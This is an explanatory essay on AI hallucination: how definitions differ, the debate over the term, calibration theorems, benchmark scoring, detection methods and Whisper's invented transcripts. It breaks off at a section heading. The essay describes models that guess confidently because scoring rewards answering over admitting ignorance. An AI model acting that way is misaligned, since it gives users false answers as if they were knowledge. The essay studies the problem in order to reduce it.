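- **A lucky guess.** A chatbot gives a stranger's birthday as 10 September. Nothing in its training data indicates the date, but it happens to be right.
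- **A hedged falsehood.** The chatbot writes "I'm not sure, but it may be 10 September", and the real date is in March.
- **A copied misconception.** The chatbot states that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, as many texts in its training data do.
- **A miscounted letter.** Asked how many times "r" occurs in "refrigerator", the chatbot answers three. There are four.

| Definition | Lucky guess | Hedged falsehood | Copied misconception | Miscounted letter |
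|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful to a source | Only if the task has a source | Only if the task has a source | Only if the task has a source | Yes |
| False about the world | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Without support in the training data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrong and worded as certain | No | No | Yes | Yes |

No two rows are the same. In the first row, the word "refrigerator" is in the question, so a wrong count misrepresents the source. The other three answers are hallucinations only if the chatbot is working from a document that does not support them. For example, if an article repeats the misconception about the Great Wall, a summary that includes it is faithful to the article.

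Definitions of hallucination based on truth differ from those based on evidence in how they classify a lucky guess. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts it as a "procedural hallucination", in which every statement is true but the model reached it through flawed reasoning or without a proper basis in its training data. There is good reason to include a correctly guessed birthday, since the same process would produce a wrong date for almost anyone else, although a reader who checks the date will find no error.

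"Support" also needs a definition. The correct sum of two long numbers may appear nowhere in the training data, but it would be absurd to call it a hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* avoids this problem by also counting statements that follow logically from the training data as supported, although it is hard to check what follows from billions of pages.

The last row is based on how the answer is worded. If it were based on the probability the model assigned to the answer, a wrong birthday stated without hedging might not count.

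The miscounted letter is the only case that counts under all four definitions, yet it is not a typical hallucination. The word was in the question, so the chatbot did not have to invent a missing fact. Language models receive words as tokens rather than separate letters, which probably contributed to the error. This is unrelated to gaps in their knowledge of strangers' birthdays.

These differences affect published hallucination rates. Suppose a model gives 100 answers without a source document, ten of each kind in the table and 60 that are correct and well supported. Its hallucination rate is 30% if the word means false, and also 30% if it means unsupported by the training data, but only 20 answers meet both definitions. If the word means wrong and worded as certain, the rate is 20%, and the developer could reduce it to zero by adding "I'm not sure" to every answer without correcting any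 of them. *LAAF* does not combine frequencies from different studies, partly because their definitions are incompatible.

### The case against the word

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* defends the term by analogy with psychology, where a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real. According to Maleki and colleagues, Østergaard and a colleague objected in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that AI has no sensory perceptions, and that a chatbot's errors come from its data and prompts, whereas a person hallucinates without a stimulus. They also argued that the word stigmatises people with schizophrenia by linking their symptoms to faulty software. Annette Gerstenberg also considers the term misleading and potentially stigmatising, and typical of the early vocabulary of a new field, according to the University of Potsdam's *Zur kritischen Betrachtung des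 Begriffs Halluzination* (2025).

Another objection, made in an article from United Nations University, is that the metaphor shifts blame from developers to the software and distracts from causes such as incomplete training data and missing fact-checks. Some critics suspect that the industry chose the word for this reason. Pearson also distrusts the industry but thinks the term's history is evidence against a deliberate plan, since researchers had coined it long before there was a product to promote.

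Pearson objects more to the suggestion that false outputs are exceptions in a system that normally reports reality. In the older image-processing sense, everything the program added was hallucinated, whether or not it matched the real face. He prefers that sense for chatbots too, because the same process generates their true and false statements, although this usage leaves readers without a word for the false ones.

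"Confabulation" is a common alternative. BLOG@CACM's *Fantasy, the Restrained AI Cousin of Hallucination* explains it as filling the gaps between known things with plausible stories. This fits an invented dissertation title well, since the author and the university are real and only the title is missing. However, the word also comes from the study of mental disorders, so Maleki and colleagues favour "fact fabrication" among the alternatives they collected. In ordinary English, though, fabricating evidence is deliberate, so this term can mislead too.

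Both alternatives are narrower than "hallucination" because they suit invented facts but not the miscounted letter or the copied misconception. This could be an advantage if those errors have different causes. So far, journalists have not used the words to make such distinctions. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) refers to "confabulated" quotes in a book and "AI-hallucinated" quotes in a news story, apparently with the same meaning.

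In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject "hallucinate", "confabulate" and the philosophers' term "bullshit". They compare each term with research on the human behaviour it names and conclude that none fits chatbots, even as a metaphor, because the human mind is the wrong model for these mistakes.

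## Is hallucination a form of overconfidence?

The case for treating hallucination as the old calibration problem is short:

1. A hallucination is a falsehood that a model states confidently.
2. A model that states falsehoods confidently is overconfident.
3. So hallucination is a form of overconfidence, the error that researchers had already measured in image classifiers.

The word "confidently" refers to the chatbot's wording in the first premise but to the model's probabilities in the second, so the argument works only if unhedged wording comes with a high probability. Some definitions of hallucination don't mention confidence. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Adam Kalai gave at MIT, defines it as false information that a language model outputs.

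In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each answer looks certain by itself. But if the model had given one date a probability of 90%, three attempts would have produced three different dates less than 3% of the time. The model almost certainly spread its probability over many dates.

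The question about Kalai's dissertation is weaker evidence because it has only one answer from each of three models, and each model's confidence in its invented title could have been close to 100%. GPT-4o gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek as "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", and Llama as "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning".

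### Why a calibrated model invents facts

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that good calibration can itself lead to hallucination. They consider facts that follow no rule, such as what and where a particular woman ate for lunch last Tuesday. Predicting the words in sentences about such facts is useful on a phone keyboard, which might suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But a program that composed these sentences unprompted would nearly always write something false.

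Their definition of calibration applies to claims rather than tokens. If a model is calibrated, the claims it generates with a probability of about one in a million appear in real text about one time in a million, on average. Calibration over tokens would be too weak a condition. Old trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it, had well-calibrated token probabilities but produced mostly gibberish.

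The proof starts from the fact that real text regularly contains facts that were absent from the training text. A calibrated model must therefore assign unseen claims, taken together, a probability close to how often they appear in real text. The model cannot distinguish the true unseen claims from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

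To estimate how often real text states something new, Kalai and Vempala use a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that she has seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species she has never seen is then about 20%. Likewise, the share of training facts that appear exactly once estimates the share of future facts that will be new. With at least 99% probability over training sets,

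hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, that nobody prompts the model, and that after training all unseen claims are equally likely to be true.

The third term limits where the bound is useful. The term is negligible for lunches, because there are vastly more false combinations of person, food, place and day than true ones. But a birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is 300/364, or 82%, and the bound is informative only if more than 82% of birthdays appear just once.

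*Innovation* (2026), a follow-up paper, examines how much the bound depends on the assumption that real text is expected to state all unseen claims equally often. Without this assumption, the error term grows with the training set, and the bound becomes uninformative once the number of documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen claims divided by the number of true facts. For birthdays, a few hundred documents would be enough to make it uninformative.

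### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues (2025) derived a more general bound by turning generation into a classification task. They divided all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Half the items in the task are valid texts sampled from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The Is-It-Valid problem is to label each item correctly as valid or an error.

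Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. It accepts a text if its probability for that text is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If err_iiv is the share of items it labels wrongly, then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the size of the difference between how often the model generates texts that it would accept and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

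The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies errors in generation. If it accepts a false text, the model gives that text a probability of more than 1/|E|. The same text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the classifier rejects valid texts, the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, and so at most |V|/|E| in total. Provided δ is small, the model still gives rejected texts as a group about as much probability as the training distribution does, so most of this must go to false texts.

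Take one stranger whose birthday the model has never seen, and leave "I don't know" aside for the moment. There is one valid answer and there are 364 errors, so the threshold is 1/364. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about all the errors and wrong about the valid date, which makes err_iiv one half. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The bound is then

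err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 = 99.73%

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

This derivation traces hallucination to errors in classification, as the paper's authors say, but not to errors in calibration. The classifier in the example fails because it has no information about the stranger, not because any of its probabilities are too high. Other kinds of classification error also lead to hallucination, such as those caused by using a model unsuited to the task. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter before answering, reliably gives the correct answer of one.

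### One birthday in five

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues combine this bound with the birdwatcher's estimate. They assume that each person's birthday is random and unrelated to anything else in the training data. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate, sr, is the share of the N training examples that give the birthday of someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. |E| is now 364, the number of wrong answers to one question.

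If the singleton rate is 20% and there are a billion training examples, the two middle terms are 0.55% and 0.50%, so a model with δ = 0 must get at least 18.9% of birthday questions wrong. With only a million examples, this lower bound drops to 7.7%, because chance variation makes the estimate less certain. The usual summary, that a model hallucinates at least 20% of the time if it saw 20% of the facts only once, is a good approximation for very large training sets.

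The errors need not concern people who appear only once in the training data. To show that the bound cannot be much improved, Kalai and colleagues describe a model that memorises every birthday in its training data, including those that appear only once, and picks a random date for anyone else. The number of people who appear once matters because it indicates how many are missing from the data. If a fifth of the questions concern missing people, this model answers 20% × 364/365 = 19.9% of all birthday questions wrongly.

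Although the wording of the model's answer sounds certain, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. It assigns a 0.27% chance to a stranger's birthday being 10 September, and over many strangers that date is correct 0.27% of the time.

The theory also predicts which facts a base model should get right. Models rarely invent the capitals of countries, which appear many times in any large collection of text. The theory accounts less well for invented references to books and articles, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors, universities and indexes list the same publication in several places, so few references should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store them all. The dissertation title may belong with these references rather than with the birthdays. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments largely confirm the relationship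 between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

### Two measures of calibration

The calibration term in the bound, δ, compares a model's output with its training text, and only at a single threshold. Expected calibration error instead compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, so the presence of δ in the bound does not connect hallucination with the overconfidence of image classifiers.

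Three imaginary models show how far the measures can diverge. Each receives many questions about strangers' birthdays, and in its training text the answer to such a question is always a date.

| How the model answers | Wrong answers | Gap between confidence and accuracy | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gives one arbitrary date a probability of 100% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
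| Always answers "I don't know" | 0% | No dates to score | 100% |

A model that spreads its probability evenly across all dates hallucinates as often as one that always settles on a single date, but only the second is overconfident. If the second model's probability for its chosen date were slightly below 100%, temperature scaling could flatten its distribution into an even spread. This would remove the overconfidence but still leave 99.7% of answers wrong. Temperature scaling would not change the first model, because an even spread stays even at any temperature. At least for base models, then, hallucination is not a form of overconfidence, since it can occur without overconfidence and can remain after overconfidence is removed.

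The last row shows why the theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that abstains generates "I don't know" far more often than its training text does, so δ is large and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues describe an even simpler way to avoid hallucination, which is a program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Poor calibration is a fault to correct in a classifier, but they conclude in their 2026 paper that a model trained to be a reliable assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

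Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to prevent hallucination. Suppose people answer 90% of such questions and admit ignorance in the other 10%. A calibrated base model copies those proportions, so when asked about people missing from its training data, it abstains on 10% of the questions and invents a date for the rest. The admissions reflect what the writers didn't know, which has little to do with gaps in the model's training.

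Kalai and colleagues explain why ordinary training keeps δ small. If we multiply the probabilities of all the texts the model would accept by a number s, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1, the slope of the log loss at s = 1 has magnitude δ. If δ is not close to zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training has not finished.

Overconfidence in the image classifiers of 2017 and invented birthdays in base language models have different causes, although both kinds of model are trained with log loss. Log loss made the classifiers overconfident through repeated training on images they already labelled correctly. Even a base model that trains on each text only once and has excellent calibration cannot learn a birthday that nobody wrote down.

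### Calibration after post-training

The case for calling hallucination a form of overconfidence is stronger for post-trained models, which are the ones most people use. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how its answers are rated. The base model was well calibrated, and the post-trained one was noticeably worse. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as post-training reducing hallucination but worsening calibration. On that reading, hallucination and miscalibration moved in opposite directions, so they cannot be the same error. Kalai and Vempala caution, however, that calibration on the answer letters A to D is not the same as calibration over generated facts.

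*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer to that second kind, because it measures calibration over the meanings of answers rather than their exact wording. Nearly all the base models tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Post-training could break this calibration, and so could letting a base model reason step by step before answering a mathematics problem, though the reasoning made it underconfident.

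Other studies find that post-training makes models overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) compared open models before and after instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good replies. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the tuned models were visibly overconfident whichever set of examples their developers had used. Label smoothing, which also makes image classifiers less confident, reduced the calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy.

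*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 by rewording each question in several ways. Pooling the answers across wordings hardly improved the base model's calibration, which suggests that it was already well calibrated on each wording. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording. Earlier researchers had described post-training as "collapsing" a model's distribution of outputs onto fewer answers.

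Such a collapse could turn one of the imaginary models into another. If post-training takes probability that was spread evenly across dates and concentrates it on 10 September, the model becomes overconfident while its error rate stays the same. If it instead moves that probability to "I don't know", the errors disappear. The outcome depends on what the developers reward.

The conversation format also affects a model's confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when it comes from the user. It also notes that models trained on human preferences may shift their confidence to agree with a user's beliefs.

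### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' requests out of ten. Even there, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points as an unhelpful reply, while a fair reply containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6.

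Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, which can rank a model above one that makes fewer errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, according to Kalai and colleagues. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

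A model that hallucinates by guessing need not be overconfident, although some take the guessing explanation as support for the view that hallucination is overconfidence. A student who fills in every blank on an exam may know that most of the guesses are wrong. Similarly, if a model assigns a probability of 0.27% to 10 September being someone's birthday and gives that date anyway, the fault is in the decision to answer.

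The same scoring can also distort the probabilities when developers train models with it. According to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers is known to worsen calibration and increase hallucination. In the paper's alternative, the model answers each question several times. A correct answer gets extra reward if it agrees with the others, and an incorrect answer gets extra reward if it disagrees with them. A model trained this way should give wrong answers that vary, so that agreement becomes a good measure of confidence. A user who sees only one answer could still receive a false one, unless the program checks for agreement and abstains when there is none.

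Kalai and colleagues would rather change the scoring. If a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining costs nothing, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − L × (1 − p)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns 0, a guess with probability p of being correct has a positive expected score only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 point makes guessing worthwhile when p is above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Such penalties are old, and several national exams have used them. The proposal is to state the rule in every question and to add it to the benchmarks that developers already care about, because those benchmarks would easily outweigh a separate hallucination test.

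### How often recent models answer wrongly

Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on four leading models of late 2025, using the SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, independently, and then checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, the program returns the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

The published scores with and without a one-point penalty are enough to calculate the shares of right, wrong and missing answers. The table gives these shares for questions that did not mention a scoring rule.

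| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy but gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 or Grok 4, because it declined a third of the questions. The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

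The blog Live in the Future reports results for somewhat newer models on AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge. GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 57% and a "hallucination rate" of 86%, compared with hallucination rates of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The hallucination rate is presumably the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or abstained on. It cannot be a share of all questions, because 57% and 86% add up to more than 100%. On this reading, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on 6%. The blog's figure of 1.51 false answers for every correct one, which comes from dividing 86 by 57, would then be too high.

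### Guesses and firm mistakes

The share of wrong answers that the safeguard removes is a rough estimate of how many were guesses. If a model guesses evenly among 365 dates, two guesses will match only about once in 365 tries, so the safeguard catches nearly all errors of that kind. It misses wrong answers that the model gives both times, which are more likely to reflect real overconfidence. The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. It removed only one third for Claude Opus 4.5, perhaps because that model had already declined many of the questions on which it would have guessed. The safeguard doesn't separate guesses from overconfidence exactly, because a model can repeat an answer by chance or misjudge whether two answers agree.

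Token probabilities also contain signs of doubt that the wording hides. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, measured the entropy at each step of an answer:

h = −Σ p_v log p_v

The sum runs over every token v that could come next, and p_v is its probability. Entropy is zero if one token is certain, and it rises as the probability spreads. An even choice among 365 options has an entropy of 5.9.

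Their detector first collects the token entropies of answers known to be sound. For a new answer, it finds the share of these reference values that lie below the answer's average entropy and the share that lie below its highest entropy. The score is the geometric mean of the two shares. If the average exceeds 90% of the reference values and the highest exceeds 99%, the score is √(0.90 × 0.99), or 0.94, which suggests a hallucination. In tests of ten models on eight sets of questions, the detector did better than any other method that needs only one answer and its token probabilities, and about as well as methods that generate several answers. This would not be possible if post-trained models were nearly certain of everything they made up. Because the detector relies on high entropy, it is least likely to catch the errors that do fit the definition of overconfidence.

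Telling the models how an answer would be scored also raised the penalised score of every model. Kalai and colleagues added to each question that abstaining would earn half a point, which is equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Some of the models' earlier wrong answers must have been guesses that they could withhold.

The models did not withhold enough answers under harsher rules. With stated stakes equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The scores alone can't show whether the models overestimated their chances of being right or estimated them soundly but failed to apply the rule.

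Stated confidence gives more direct evidence. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, also compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy. In mid-2025 every reported score was below 30%, and most models had a calibration error above 70%. Underconfidence could not produce so large an error at such low accuracy, so these models must have greatly overestimated their chances of being right. But Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error does not measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error.

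## Is hallucination a failure on unfamiliar inputs?

A classifier of cats and dogs must answer "cat" or "dog" even when shown an aeroplane, and a language model must produce words even when asked about a fact it never learned. Both then answer without the knowledge they need, which suggests that hallucination is the text version of confident errors on out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Liu and colleagues make this comparison and call the classifier's answer a "hallucination". Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) also compare the two problems in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, and *AP-OOD* lists hallucination as a possible result of giving a model input unlike its training data.

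A missing label can't explain why a language model gets a stranger's birthday wrong, because the model can produce any date, including the right one, and can also abstain. The comparison with failures on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on whether not knowing the birthday makes the question itself an unfamiliar input.

### Two image detectors applied to text

Liu and colleagues adapted two OOD detectors designed for classifiers to language models. At each step, the model's last layer receives a list of numbers, the feature vector z. The layer has a weight vector w for each token, and the token's raw score is w · z + b, where b is a constant. Both detectors measure where z lies relative to these weight vectors.

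The detector called fDBD estimates how far z would have to move before another token overtook the leading one. For a leading token a and a rival c, the estimate is

distance = |(w_a − w_c) · z + (b_a − b_c)| / ‖w_a − w_c‖

Suppose the weight vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the constants are zero. If z is (3, 1), the scores are 6 and 2 and the distance is 1.41. If z is (2.2, 1.8), the scores are 4.4 and 3.6 and the distance is 0.28, so a small change to z would produce a different token. The detector divides each distance by how far z lies from the average training feature, then averages the results over the rival tokens and all the steps of the answer. A low average suggests a hallucination.

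The other detector, NCI, also starts from the average training feature. It measures how closely the direction from that average to z matches the direction of the leading token's weight vector. People outside the developer usually can't compute the average, because the training text is enormous and often secret. Liu and colleagues replaced it with the point where all the tokens' scores are as close to equal as possible.

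They first tested a small Llama model on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions, such as where a revolving door also serves as a security measure (a bank). The baseline was perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens it produces. Perplexity had an AUROC of 63.23%, NCI 66.07% and fDBD 69.24%. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%, so even the best of these scores is closer to chance.

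| Model | Questions | Perplexity | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Common sense (CSQA) | 63.23% | 66.07% | 69.24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 69.63% | 76.32% | 76.36% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.78% | 68.17% | 67.83% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Common sense (CSQA) | 61.94% | 71.60% | 72.47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.54% | 75.83% | 77.19% |
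| Qwen-3-32B | Common sense (CSQA) | 58.44% | 64.54% | 65.68% |
| Qwen-3-32B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.86% | 75.75% | 80.60% |

The adapted detectors usually beat perplexity, by varying amounts, and they need only one answer. On the reasoning tests, they also beat most methods that compare several answers, perhaps because correct solutions to the same mathematics problem can take quite different steps. Liu and colleagues say the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long. TriviaQA tests factual recall, so it is closer to the birthday question than the mathematics problems are.

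These results are weak evidence that the two errors have a shared cause, because the test questions were ordinary. One of the mathematics problems is about how much a woman earns by selling her ducks' eggs. A detector that responded only to unusual inputs would have found little, so the scores must reflect something else, most likely cases where several tokens had similar probabilities. Liu and colleagues say that both kinds of detection amount to measuring a model's uncertainty.

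If an OOD detector finds wrong answers, that does not prove the questions were out of distribution, because the signal it uses can have more than one cause. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline for images had the same ambiguity.

One result counts slightly against the unfamiliarity explanation. Liu and colleagues also tried NCI with an average computed from CSQA's own training questions, which should have given the detector a reference point for ordinary questions of this type. The AUROC fell to 62.79%, just below that of perplexity. A better test would take questions that a model can and cannot answer, word each of them in both ordinary and strange ways, and check whether the detector's scores depend more on the wording or on whether the model can answer.

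### A default guess

The most detailed account of hallucination as a response to unfamiliarity comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They start from the fact that fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, often includes questions whose answers the base model never learned. The model has no useful link from these questions to their answers. It can still lower its loss by giving all of them the same well-chosen guess:

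P_guess = the distribution P that minimises the sum of L(P, s_i) over the unfamiliar examples

Here s_i is the target answer for example i and L is the loss. The guess does not depend on the question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would give this guess whenever it was later asked a question it couldn't answer.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B. In one version of a multiple-choice task, the target answers for the unfamiliar examples were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's probabilities for B and C moved towards 50% each. When the targets were spread evenly over A to D, the probabilities moved towards 25% each.

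In a trivia task, the researchers changed the target for unfamiliar examples to "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. They trained another model on the same number of "I don't know" targets, but assigned them without regard to familiarity. That model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. A correct answer added 2 points and a wrong one subtracted 3, so a random choice among four letters scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also subtracted 3 points, but abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

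Kang and colleagues point out that the predictions of older networks can also settle towards a constant as inputs become more unusual. A model that gives 25% to each of four letters is highly uncertain, unlike the networks that labelled static with 99% confidence.

For the trivia questions in these experiments, an "unfamiliar" question was one that the pretrained model answered badly. The researchers sampled 12 answers from the model and counted how many were wrong. They took the test questions from the same distribution as the fine-tuning questions, so the wording and subjects were ordinary. The paper treats strangely formed prompts separately, noting that they tend to produce nonsense, whereas questions beyond the model's knowledge tend to produce plausible falsehoods.

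The remedy resembles one for images. Hein and colleagues reduced confidence on noise by including noise in training, and Kang and colleagues got a model to abstain by including questions it could not answer. But a developer can generate noise without testing the classifier, whereas finding questions for "I don't know" training requires testing what the particular model knows, because those questions look like any others.

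### A familiar name

Some post-trained models have an internal check for unfamiliar subjects. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is active by default leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question is about something the model has learned a lot about, features that represent "known entities" suppress this circuit. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about the unknown "Michael Batkin".

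The researchers tested this explanation by artificially activating the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then claimed, quite consistently, that he plays chess. The model can also make up an answer without any intervention when it recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, because the known-entity features suppress the default reply.

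This is good evidence that a failed novelty check causes some hallucinations. But the check failed because the name was familiar, and it worked on the unfamiliar one. The closest parallel in images is an unlisted fish that an OOD detector accepts because it resembles a listed one. Even then, the fish is new to the classifier, whereas the language model has already encountered the person and lacks only a particular fact about them. Models usually learn more about people whose names appear often, so recognising a name is a useful substitute for knowing the answer, but it doesn't show which facts the model has learned.

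Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that the tools may introduce artefacts. The experiment also does not show how many of Claude's hallucinations begin this way.

### Sentences from silence

In speech recognition, some inputs that lead to hallucination are unusual. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's transcription program, in spring 2023. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group. In 187 recordings, or 1.4%, Whisper added phrases that nobody had said. After "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", for example, it added "Thank you for watching!" About 38% of the transcripts with added text contained something harmful, such as violence, an invented medical condition or a link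 to a website.

The researchers found these cases by transcribing every recording twice and looking for passages that changed. They would have missed any invented passage that was the same both times, so the true rate may be higher.

They suspected that long pauses were partly responsible, because Whisper then has to transcribe background noise. Non-speech made up 41% of the average recording in the aphasia group and 15% in the control group, and the hallucination rates were 1.7% and 1.2%, respectively. Within each group, however, the share of non-speech differed by less than two percentage points between recordings with and without hallucinations. Recordings with more words also had more hallucinations, so silence was only part of the explanation.

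Recordings with no speech give a clearer test. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that the correct transcript is then empty, so any text is a hallucination. It cites a finding from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) that a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of such inputs. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.88% for the same version on a different collection. Aparin, Popov and colleagues reduced this to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal features while it ran, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

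In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 20 speech models on less extreme inputs. They compared several collections of recordings with LibriSpeech, a standard set of clear readings from audiobooks. They measured how unusual each collection was by how far the average features inside a model moved from their values on LibriSpeech. The increase in hallucinated transcripts correlated strongly with this distance (0.91). Whisper large-v3 hallucinated on 0.3% of the LibriSpeech recordings, 4.5% of medical conversations, 15.8% of recordings from homes and 17.6% of air traffic control messages.

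The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on a language model's labels, which matched a human judge's about 60% of the time. Two human judges agreed 71% of the time. Ordinary word errors also increased with distance from LibriSpeech, nearly as consistently as hallucinations did. Unusual recordings therefore make transcription worse in general, including by causing more hallucinations.

Unusual audio does not make every program invent text. Koenecke and colleagues gave the same 187 recordings to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI and found no comparable hallucinations. The comparison favoured those services, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed. The result still suggests that a program's design matters, and the researchers suspected that Whisper's reliance on language modelling was responsible. They believed at the time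 that the problem was specific to OpenAI, but *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four other speech models produced text for between 25.2% and 35.5% of noise-only files. A model trained to recognise uncertain signals did so for 4.5%.

Hallucination on noise-only recordings closely matches the older out-of-distribution (OOD) problem. The input is unlike ordinary speech, a detector can recognise this without the correct transcript, and rejecting the input prevents the error.

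Noise can also activate meaningful concepts in other networks. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) gave an image model pictures of random noise and used sparse autoencoders to separate its activity into recognisable concepts. They found many coherent ones. The number of active concepts also rose as the researchers scrambled real images or text. When a language model summarised documents, the pattern of concepts active while it processed a document predicted how unfaithful its summary would be. This links hallucination to activity that noise also produces, but it does not show that the documents were unusual.

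### A familiar question with a missing answer

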